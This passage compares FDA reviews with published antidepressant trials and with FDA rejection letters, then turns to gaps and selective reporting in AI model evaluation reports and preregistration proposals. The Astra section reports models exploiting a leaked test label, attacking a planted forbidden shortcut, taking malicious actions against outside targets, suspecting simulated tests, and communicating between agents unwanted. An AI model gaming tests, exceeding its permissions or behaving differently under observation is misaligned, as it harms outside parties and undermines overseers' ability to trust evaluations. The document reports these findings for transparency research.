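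The sponsor also submits the trial data, which FDA staff analyse for themselves. Medical and statistical reviewers then judge whether the drug clearly beat placebo on the primary outcome named in the plan. If the sponsor's best result comes from a different outcome, or from a different analysis of the same outcome, the reviewers can see that this was not the planned test.

When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes these reviews in an approval package on its Drugs@FDA website, after blacking out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which federal law protects. Outsiders can still extract the main result of each trial and compare it with the journal article.

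### Twelve antidepressants and 74 trials

Erick Turner's group first made this comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They obtained FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the literature for a paper on each trial. The FDA approved most of the drugs before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so doctors could not have found a full list of the trials in any public registry.

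| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes (94%), but the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials successful (51%).

The count of 11 trials "published as if positive" depends on the researchers' opinion of what each paper conveyed, and another team might have counted differently. The number of unpublished trials depends much less on opinion. The FDA did not consider some trials positive, and 61% of those were never published in a journal, compared with 3% of the positive ones.

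The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger than they were. Researchers who combine antidepressant trials usually express the benefit as an effect size, the difference between the average scores on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' scores vary). The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, a benefit of about 2.5 points would appear to be about 3.3. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

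The drugs still did better than placebo in the FDA's data, but by less than doctors would have concluded from the published papers. The 2008 study could not determine whether failed trials went unpublished because companies did not submit them, because journals rejected them, or both.

### Did reporting improve for newer drugs?

The 2022 update covers four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013: desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. Turner and colleagues found 30 trials of these drugs, with 13,747 patients, in the FDA's reviews. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as negative, six were never published, and two appeared only in a paper that led with a positive result.

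Seven out of 15, or 47%, is a large improvement on the older drugs. The update reports the older figure as four of 37 trials, or 11%, slightly different from the original study's three of 36. But about half of the negative trials of the newer drugs were still missing or misleading.

Vilazodone had the worst record. The FDA's files contain seven trials of the drug, two positive and five negative, and only the two positive ones were published in a journal. The effect size was 0.28 in the published articles and 0.16 in the FDA's data. A company might reasonably say that three of the negative trials tested the wrong dose, because they used no more than 20 mg a day and both positive trials used 40 mg. But the other two negative trials went up to 100 mg, and a doctor would want to know about all five.

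None of the six unpublished trials has a registry number in the list compiled by Turner and colleagues, so a reader searching the public registries would probably not have found them either. All 22 trials with a number reached a journal in some form. Among the negative trials, all eight with a number reached a journal, compared with one of the seven without. This fits the idea that registration makes it harder to leave a failed trial unpublished. But five of the seven negative trials without a number tested vilazodone, so the history of one drug could explain most of the pattern.

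Registration did less to protect readers from the misleading paper about desvenlafaxine. The paper combined two trials, 309 and 317, which had both failed on their planned analysis. Many patients drop out of antidepressant trials, so researchers have to decide how to handle the missing scores. The planned method carried each dropout's last recorded score forward to the end of the trial. The paper instead used a statistical model that draws on the scores from all of a patient's visits, and the pooled result was statistically significant.

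That result appeared in the abstract and at the start of the results section, while the trials' separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of that section. Turner and colleagues checked whether pooling alone could have produced a significant result by combining the FDA's figures for the planned analysis. They got an effect size of 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), so the significant result must have come from the change of method.

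Many statisticians prefer the second method, but readers could not easily tell that the planned one had failed. Both trials were on ClinicalTrials.gov, so anyone could have confirmed that they existed. But a short registry entry usually names an outcome without specifying how the researchers will handle dropouts, and it doesn't let an outsider rerun the analysis. The FDA could detect the change because it had both the full plan and the data.

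### How firm is the improvement?

Overall, the inflation of effect size halved, but the size of the improvement depends on which doses the researchers include.

| Trials compared | Effect size, FDA | Effect size, journals | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Newer drugs, broad choice of doses | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Newer drugs, only clearly approved doses | 0.33 | 0.33 | about 0 |

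The last row covers only approved doses. This comparison is reasonable because patients take those doses, but it removes many of the failures, since the FDA chooses which doses to approve partly based on which ones succeeded in trials. Failures are the results most likely to go missing, so the last row does not show that the problem has gone away.

The sample is also small. *An Update on Reporting Bias in the Antidepressant Literature*, an earlier conference version of the work by Turner, Alavi and colleagues, tested the gap between FDA and journal effect sizes and found it statistically significant for the older drugs (P = 0.001) but not for the newer ones (P = 0.25). The 2022 paper gives no such test, because the usual methods assume that the two effect sizes come from separate trials, and here the trials overlap. So 0.05 is a best estimate, and the true inflation for the newer drugs could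 be zero or as large as for the older ones.

The thirty trials may also provide less information than thirty independent publication decisions would, because a company often plans all its publications for a drug together. All eight badly reported trials involved vilazodone or desvenlafaxine. The two drugs approved in 2013 had none, which might reflect better reporting across the industry or just greater openness at two companies.

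The study covers only whether one class of drugs worked, so it cannot show whether companies have become more open about side effects. Turner and colleagues think the registration and reporting laws played a major part in the improvement, but they concede that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have had much the same effect without the laws.

### Drugs that the FDA refused

Approval packages exist only for approved drugs. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the sponsor a "complete response letter", which lists the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them. For years the agency generally kept these letters confidential, and outsiders had to rely on what the company chose to announce. This information matters even though few doctors will ever prescribe a refused drug, because patients may join later trials of it and other companies may be testing similar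 drugs.

Company press releases left out most of the FDA's reasons for refusing to approve drugs. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters with the press releases that followed. The agency had given 687 reasons, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites this research as a reason to publish the letters.

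An FDA task force had already proposed releasing the letters in 2010, but companies objected that they contained confidential business information, and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner who also considered releasing them, said after leaving office that the real obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact them.

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024 and called the release "radical transparency". It did little to close the gap. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, noted that all the letters concerned drugs that were later approved, and that the vast majority were already in the public approval packages.

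The September 2025 release was more useful. The FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly after sending them. It said it would redact trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but not company names.

The agency has not kept this promise consistently. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking for advance notice and a chance to contest each release. The firm argued that some published letters had shown competitors how to win approval. The FDA then stopped publishing letters for almost three months, until it posted 14 on 10 July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of another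 pause, but the agency posted a prominent new letter within a week. By 2 December it had published both of that month's most closely watched refusals (Hobbs, 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*).

The FDA's legal authority to publish rejection letters is also uncertain. Its regulations treat the existence of an unapproved application as confidential unless it is already public. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, argued in BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* that publishing certain letters is therefore "just not legal". The agency has proposed a rule to remove the presumption of confidentiality and has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish the letters. For now, the practice depends heavily on the agency's leadership, and the commissioner who introduced it left in May 2026.

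### One refusal, described twice

In the November case, the letter concerned Summit Therapeutics' application to sell ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug. The application relied on a trial with two primary outcomes. Patients on the drug went longer before their cancer grew or they died, but they did not live significantly longer.

On 15 November Summit Therapeutics announced that the FDA had refused the application because the trial had not shown a statistically significant survival benefit. The company added that no approved treatment for these patients had shown one. It also described a post hoc analysis with longer follow-up of western patients, in which the rate of death was 24% lower with the drug.

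The FDA published its letter two days later. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety* describes further objections:

- Patients enrolled in China accounted for 93% of the events behind the result on cancer growth, so the FDA could not tell whether it applied to Americans. The agency had warned the company about this in March 2023 and again in May 2025.
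- The benefit was modest, given the risk of serious side effects.
- The post hoc survival analysis was only exploratory. Follow-up had also ended earlier for patients in China than for those in North America and Europe.

Summit's announcement accurately gave the main reason for the refusal and labelled the survival analysis as post hoc. But readers needed the letter to see that the FDA also doubted the evidence itself. An investor or patient who had only the announcement might have thought the agency was demanding something no other drug had achieved.

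Companies do not always accept the FDA's account. When the agency published an earlier letter about Capricor Therapeutics' treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, the company complained that it had received no warning and that the FDA had misread its data. Publishing the letters at least lets outsiders compare the two positions. In *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, financial analysts told BioSpace that companies have begun to describe refusals more fully, though one analyst said she had not yet seen a formal study of the effect.

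### What the letters leave out

Nobody could repeat Turner's antidepressant study with these letters alone. A complete response letter explains why the FDA refused an application, whereas an approval package contains reviews of each of the drug's trials. Many letters also have little to do with trial results. BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* reports an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies in which more than half of the refusals involved manufacturing problems. Minutes of meetings between companies and the FDA remain private. If a company abandons a drug before applying for approval, there is no letter.

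Under a policy adopted in 2014, the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, publishes clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of each trial that companies submit with their applications. These reports can run to thousands of pages and normally include the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. The policy is broader than the FDA's approval packages because it also covers applications that the agency refuses or companies withdraw. The agency suspended most publication in 2018 and began to restart it in 2023.

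A study report gives outsiders much more detail than an FDA review, but the company writes it. The FDA review contains an independent judgement on whether the trial succeeded, so readers don't have to work that out from a very long document. Ideally, readers would have both. The FDA now intends to publish study reports for approved drugs too, according to *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026).

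FDA reviewers had seen the results of the 23 unpublished trials of older antidepressants, in some cases many years before 2008, while doctors were reading journals in which 94% of trials looked positive. The agency used what it knew to help decide which drugs to approve, but it did not correct the published record. Outside researchers did, and they could do so only because the FDA's reviews were public. An independent body that reviewed AI evaluations would likewise need the developer's plan, the full results and the freedom to publish its findings.

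## What can an outsider tell today about tests missing from an AI report?

No reader of a model report has the kind of access that the FDA's reviewers had to each trial's plan and all of its data. To find what a report leaves out, a reader can compare it with a checklist, the developer's earlier reports, or other people's tests of the same model. These comparisons reveal many omissions, but rarely a test that the developer ran privately and never mentioned.

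### Five ways a test can be missing

| Omission | Example | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never ran the test | Nobody checks whether copies of the model will conspire with each other | Little, unless the developer admits the gap |
| The developer ran the test but did not report it | A company runs 12 tests and publishes ten | Usually nothing |
| Testers used weak elicitation or a different version of the model | They test an early draft without giving it any tools | A lot, if the report gives the version and settings |
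| The developer changed the metric or scoring rule | A task now counts as solved if one attempt in five succeeds | A lot, if both reports explain their scoring |
| The developer dropped the test after the previous model | Last year's hacking test does not appear this year | That the test has gone, though perhaps not why |

An outsider cannot tell whether a test missing from a report was never run or was run and left out. Its absence is therefore not evidence of concealment. The testers may have run out of time before the release, or the developer may have left out the results because they would help someone build a weapon.

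### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The most detailed checklist for this kind of report is STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and they cite CONSORT as a precedent. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and only those that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

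- **Threat:** what danger the test is relevant to, which results would rule that danger in or out, and a sample question with an answer
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, what form they take, and who or what graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques testers used to get its best performance
- **Performance:** typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
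- **Baseline:** how well people did on the same test, or another point of comparison
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it and whether the developer preregistered this, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM lets the developer leave those out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body and publishes a statement from that body.

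Like CONSORT, STREAM assesses how well a report describes a test rather than the quality of the test itself, so a developer could score highly by fully describing a useless test.

### Three reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose some of the most detailed reports at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or had said too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

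For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, but only one made the initial ratings for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their ratings to the companies for comment before finalizing them. All three had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which is probably why the comparison counts 23. Of these, 16 were each met at least partially by at least one report for some test, and eight of the 16 were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partially.

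Reporting on individual tests scored much lower than this combined figure. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test, on fixing laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19. Each developer could have improved its report considerably by copying what the others already did.

Three of the details missing from every report matter most here:

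- None gave a sample question from a benchmark. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether it required the model to recall facts or to plan.
- None described elicitation in full.
- None specified concretely which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual benchmarks, but did not explain how results on several of them would combine into a judgement of higher risk.

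Omitting context can also change how readers interpret a published score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources and found that the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of one test.

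The o3 report contains a clearer example of how the scoring rule matters. OpenAI used a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, in a format where the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested them in a harder format where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not using it, but a reader of the report would still have missed a real gain in a dangerous skill.

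Reed and colleagues warn that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry, and that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings. More fundamentally, they could rate only the tests that the reports mentioned. If a developer had run another biology benchmark and left it out of its report, the ratings of its other tests would have been the same.

### Missing details across 5,816 models

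Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at far more results in less depth. They built a public tool that combines records from leaderboards, developers and independent testers. It holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and marks the information each result lacks.

The tool checks for a few basic settings that another tester would need to rerun an evaluation. For every test, these include the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the tool had results from both the developer and an independent tester. The independent testers supplied 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

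These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out, because the database may have taken only the score from a long report that also gave the setting. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, but this may be because nobody had a routine way to enter a link. Proposals for such plans exist, including a protocol called PREP-Eval.

Readers can also check a score by looking for someone else's result on the same test, but only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Different settings can easily cause such gaps, so a difference doesn't show that anyone chose a flattering number. Reuel and colleagues found that independent results were more common for safety benchmarks than for general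 ones, but developers often build their own tests for the most dangerous skills, and outsiders cannot rerun those.

Academic papers are not a reliable substitute. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. The median paper also tested models well behind the best available at the time. A reassuring score in one of these papers may therefore come from an old model tested without its most useful features.

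It is hard to say whether openness is improving overall. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. But Gringras and Salahshoor note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how open developers are, fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions. Both could be true, since a company can describe its safety tests in more detail while disclosing less about other things.

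### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an unusually long model report. In it, OpenAI explains why it dropped several tests and acknowledges some that nobody completed. It dropped two tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack the model, and two hacking tests, because they were saturated, meaning that recent models do so well on them that the scores are no longer very informative. It replaced another hacking test with newer benchmarks and expert assessments.

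Dropping the hacking tests could hardly have made Astra look safer, because OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the threshold in its safety policy that covers attacks on well-defended systems. Readers have more reason to worry when a developer drops tests and then concludes that a model falls below a threshold. In biology, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical capability, the level at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, and concluded that Astra fell below it. But it also reported the two retired tests one last time, so readers can check whether the change affected the conclusion.

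| Biological design test | Status | Best Astra score reported | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a viral shell | Kept | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of protein mutations | New | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | New | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus (lower is better) | New | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Protein binding | Retired | 0.0% | 30% |
| DNA design | Retired | 11.27% | 90% |

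Astra missed the threshold on all six tests, so on these results the swap made no difference. OpenAI also gave specific reasons for retiring the tests. In the protein-binding test, the model had to find the one working protein among five candidates without knowing how many worked, but some earlier versions worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". In the DNA test, another AI model's predictions served as the correct answers, so a high score would not have shown that the designs worked in a laboratory.

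Readers still have to trust OpenAI about the order of events. It says it was already working to replace the retired tests before it began testing Astra. It based the thresholds for the three new tests partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. But it doesn't say in its account of the tests when it set the thresholds. A threshold of 0.60 means less if someone chose it after seeing a score of 0.40. Nothing suggests this happened, but a reader can't rule it out.

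The next model report may be harder to interpret. OpenAI uses four other tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and Astra exceeded the thresholds on three. OpenAI says that two of those three may be saturated and that it is considering retiring them. If it retires them without adding others, a model with the same scores would exceed the threshold on one test out of two. Retiring them could be sound, but someone who read only the new report would see weaker evidence of danger.

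One of those two tests also shows how much elicitation can matter. It has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% but refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one. If it had published only the lower one, readers would have thought the model fell well short of the experts.

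Elsewhere, OpenAI reports only some of its results or changes how it scores a test. One set of more than 13,000 tasks measures how well a model can control its written reasoning, a skill that might help it hide something from people who monitor it. The tasks come from five existing benchmarks, but OpenAI gives results for only three because, it says, these correlated closely with results on the full set. This is plausible, but readers can't check it without the other results. OpenAI also changed its scoring on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench to match the public leaderboard more closely, and notes that this and other changes raised scores slightly.

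The most useful admissions concern work that nobody had done, because few readers would otherwise have known to ask about it. OpenAI says its tests of unwanted communication between AI agents do not cover agents working for the same user in the same coding session, although its staff had noticed this behaviour internally. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its tests of whether people can monitor Astra during long tasks.

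Outside testers can also reveal a missing test by running it themselves. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding systems. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The institute then tried a different simulation, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in two of 500.

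Astra often suspected that the institute's scenario was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. Even so, if OpenAI had reported only its own test, readers would have seen a perfect score and had little reason to suspect that a slightly different test would go badly. OpenAI deserves credit for printing both results in the same report. But it explains only the omissions it chose to mention, and readers can't tell from its explanations how many others there were.

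### Corrections and cross-references

Like registry entries, model reports change after publication, and some developers keep a dated log of the changes. According to its log for Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health benchmarks 19 days after release because it had set up the original tests wrongly. The log entry does not include the old scores, so a reader would need a saved copy of the report's first version to see how much the scores changed.

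Anthropic's logs are sometimes more precise. An entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both the old score (70.7%) and the new score (70.6%) on one benchmark. The log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 records a more important correction, which changed the description of a test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) For six days, the description had misinformed readers about how much work the model could do during that test.

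The log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a statement about the model's training data. Anthropic had said that the only questions it trained on from a puzzle benchmark were the public training questions, but it had also trained on questions from the public test set. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a separate set it had not trained on. The log made the mistake easy to find, but the developer decides what goes into it, whereas a clinical trial registry keeps old versions whether or not the researchers want it to.

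A test missing from one report may be in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its judgement of the model's risk partly on the company's earlier assessment of a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. This avoids duplicate work and is reasonable if the newer model really is less capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards, so readers need to check which configuration produced each score.

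Outsiders who compare several documents can notice changes to the thresholds as well as to the tests. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi compared Anthropic's older and newer descriptions of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under the older wording, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people who wanted to make them. Under the newer wording, it must be able to stand in for scarce human expertise, which he considers strictly harder to meet. He also complained that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the model report but a revision in its safety policy. Anthropic may have good reasons for the new wording, but someone who read only the model report could easily have thought the standard was unchanged.

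### When a developer can choose the result

A developer can also mislead readers with an accurately reported result if it ran the test many times and chose which result to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) documented private testing of many AI model variants on a public leaderboard, a website that ranks models by score. McCaslin and colleagues cite this work when they warn that selective testing could spread to safety evaluations.

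The arithmetic is similar to that of a drug trial with 20 outcomes. Suppose a developer privately tests 20 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 20 will score about 19 points above its true level on average. In practice the variants differ, so the top scorer may really be better and the developer has a good reason to release it, but its score will still tend to be too high. Private testing isn't dishonest in itself, since companies have to compare variants somehow.

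The ARC Prize Foundation published two very different results for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. It tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

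The score from the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other score gives a better idea of what Astra can do with good tools. The Next Web (2026) quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", which presumably refers to the higher score. A reader who saw only that remark would not have known that the model solved far less with the standard harness.

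Both scores were published on the same day with their harnesses named, so readers didn't have to guess what was missing. If this had been a test of a dangerous skill, the 99.9% score would have mattered more, because an attacker would also use the best tools available. A developer that wanted to look safe could have published only the 62.7% score without saying anything false.

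## What would a registered plan for AI evaluations contain?

GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles depended heavily on the harness, so a plan that named only the benchmark would have allowed very different scores. A useful registered plan has to fix many such settings, and some have no obvious equivalent in a drug trial.

Two recent proposals describe in detail what a registered plan should contain. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for a whole evaluation, from choosing its purpose to filing its final report. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) concentrates on the settings that researchers could otherwise adjust until they got the answer they wanted. Neither proposal is aimed mainly at large developers' tests for dangerous capabilities, but most of what they recommend including also applies to those tests.

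### From goals to final report

PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases, which Carro and colleagues adapted from a 1990s procedure for data-mining projects. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into small companies' computer networks. Its testers have 50 practice networks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards if the model gets into at least 40% of them. The phases would go roughly as follows.

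1. Goals: the testers write down why they are running the test, who will use the result, which version of the model they will test and how precise the answer needs to be. They also list their budget, deadlines and risks, with a fallback for each risk.
2. Design: they look at the existing tests and choose one, for a better reason than its popularity, or build their own. They also decide how they will analyse the results and measure uncertainty.
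3. Project plan: they put all this into one document with a timetable and circulate it for comments. At step 3.2 they file it in a repository that records the date.
4. Data collection: they check the set-up, try it out on a few networks if they wish, and record anything they change. They then run the full test and log the model's version, the settings and any errors.
5. Analysis: they look through the data for anything odd, carry out the planned analysis and check that its assumptions hold.
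6. Conclusions: they state what the results support and what they leave uncertain, review how the process went and decide what to do next. At step 6.4 they file the final report beside the original plan and explain every deviation.

Carro and colleagues call the two filings, at steps 3.2 and 6.4, the desirable minimum. A team can also keep its plan in a version-control system, which, like a trial registry, saves every edit.

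Explaining deviations can matter a great deal when a score is close to a threshold. Suppose the model gets into 19 of the 50 networks, or 38%. The testers then discover that faults made three of the networks impossible to get into. Without those three, the score is 19 out of 47, or 40.4%, and the developer owes the extra safeguards. Removing the faulty networks is a legitimate deviation. But a developer has little reason to look for such faults when the score is reassuring, whereas an alarming score gives it a strong reason to look for networks that were accidentally too easy. The testers could avoid this bias by committing in the plan to check every network before they see any scores.

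PREP-Eval allows substantial changes after registration. Testers run the pilot at step 4.1, after filing the plan, and at step 5.1 they may revise the analysis or exclude data after seeing the results, as long as they document their reasons. In the remdesivir trial, the change of primary outcome was easier to trust because the statisticians had seen no outcome data when they proposed it. Testers who change a scoring rule at step 5.1 have already seen the data, so readers need to know when each change was made and what the score would have been under the original rule.

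Testers can register the plan publicly, or privately with a review board or a trusted third party, and they can remove sensitive details before filing it. A private plan may still improve the testers' work, but only the people who have seen it can compare it with the report.

Carro and colleagues also want outsiders to read the plan early, because testers might otherwise run the evaluation first and file the plan afterwards. That is risky if reviewers can request changes, since even a small change would mean the finished test no longer matches the approved plan.

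### A plan reconstructed from a published study

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, five of them existing studies and one hypothetical. The first recasts a 2023 study by Casper and colleagues as if it had followed PREP-Eval. Casper's team looked for prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write obviously false statements. With ordinary prompts, about 30% of its statements were false. The reconstructed plan sets a target of more than 70%, and the team's specially generated prompts reached 74%.

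This apparent success is based on only 100 prompts. If they count as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, so the true rate could easily be below the target. The original study did not give an interval.

The reconstruction also shows that the researchers wanted varied prompts but had no agreed measure of variety. When they stopped rewarding variety during training, 61 of the 100 prompts they sampled were identical. The prompts from the main experiment were mostly about American politics and Russia. If the researchers had written a plan beforehand, they would probably have noticed that they needed to define "varied", and a reader could have judged whether the prompts met that definition.

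But the researchers did not publicly register a plan, and one written years later can't show what they intended. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misinterpreted some details of the studies they adapted. Meeting a 70% target is impressive if the researchers set it before they saw the 74% result, but the reconstruction can't establish that they did. The example shows that the form is usable, but it doesn't test whether registration changes anyone's behaviour.

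### Tests that do not suit PREP-Eval

Carro and colleagues say the protocol is poorly suited to evaluations with very short timelines, to purely exploratory work, and to routine tests with settled methods. They designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it can cover everything a large developer does to test a leading model. They have not settled who would receive the plans and manage the registry. The project's website, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, describes the paper as under review, and Carro and colleagues expect to revise the protocol as people use it.

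Taken literally, these exceptions would exclude much of a typical model report. Developers often test models in a hurry before release, explore them for unexpected behaviour, and run the same benchmarks on each new version. The exceptions make sense for the full six-phase process, since developers don't need to reconsider a benchmark's purpose every month, but they are less convincing as reasons not to register anything. Routine tests are the easiest to register because the developer can reuse the previous plan and change the model's name.

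Carro and colleagues accept that planning means doing some of the work earlier, but argue that it prevents wasteful mistakes, such as running a test and then finding that it produced too few results to analyse. They also reject the complaint that registration prevents exploration, arguing much as Goldacre did that researchers may explore as long as they label the results as exploratory.

### The settings that researchers can adjust

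Vaccaro wrote her template for behavioural experiments, in which researchers put AI models through economic games, moral dilemmas or psychological tasks to see how they respond. Researchers who use it would record the following before they collect any data:

- the exact version of the model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date they use it, because a provider may alter a model without renaming it
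- every prompt, word for word, including background instructions and examples
- the sampling settings, such as temperature
- the computing budget, including limits on answer length, time and retries
- how they will treat refusals and garbled answers
- the version and instructions of any AI model that grades the answers, and what they will do if graders disagree
- the pilot history, meaning how many prompts and which models they have already tried, and whether the results influenced their hypotheses
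- which analyses are confirmatory, meaning that they test a hypothesis fixed in advance, and which are exploratory, meaning that they look for patterns that might suggest new hypotheses.

For each confirmatory analysis, the researchers also name a primary outcome, a statistical test and a rule for interpreting the result. They confirm in writing that data collection has not begun.

How refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a risk threshold. On OpenAI's 60-question laboratory test, Astra fell short of the 80% threshold when refusals counted as wrong and passed it when refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as correct. Leaving those questions out would have given a score of about 86%, also above the threshold.

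The pilot history addresses a weakness in ordinary registration. If a researcher tries 15 versions of a prompt and registers an experiment using one that produced the effect she expected, the result will be less impressive than it looks, even if she follows her plan perfectly. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, so that readers can judge how much the search may have helped. She doesn't ask them to stop trying out prompts, which is a normal part of designing an experiment.

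Researchers can also register decisions that depend on early results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers plan to give the model more background text if it gets less than 20% of the pilot questions right, and to switch to harder questions if it gets more than 90% right. Researchers who want to show that a finding holds across several models or prompts list all of them beforehand and report every result. Registering three models and reporting all three provides better evidence than testing six and reporting only the three where the finding held.

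### 2,430 versions of one experiment

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, a human bias in which people's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen. Someone who is first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres tends to guess a greater length than someone asked about 500 kilometres. The usual index of anchoring divides the shift in people's estimates by the gap between the two starting numbers. Zero means the starting number had no effect, and 0.5 means the estimates shifted by half the gap. Typical human values are between 0.3 and 0.6.

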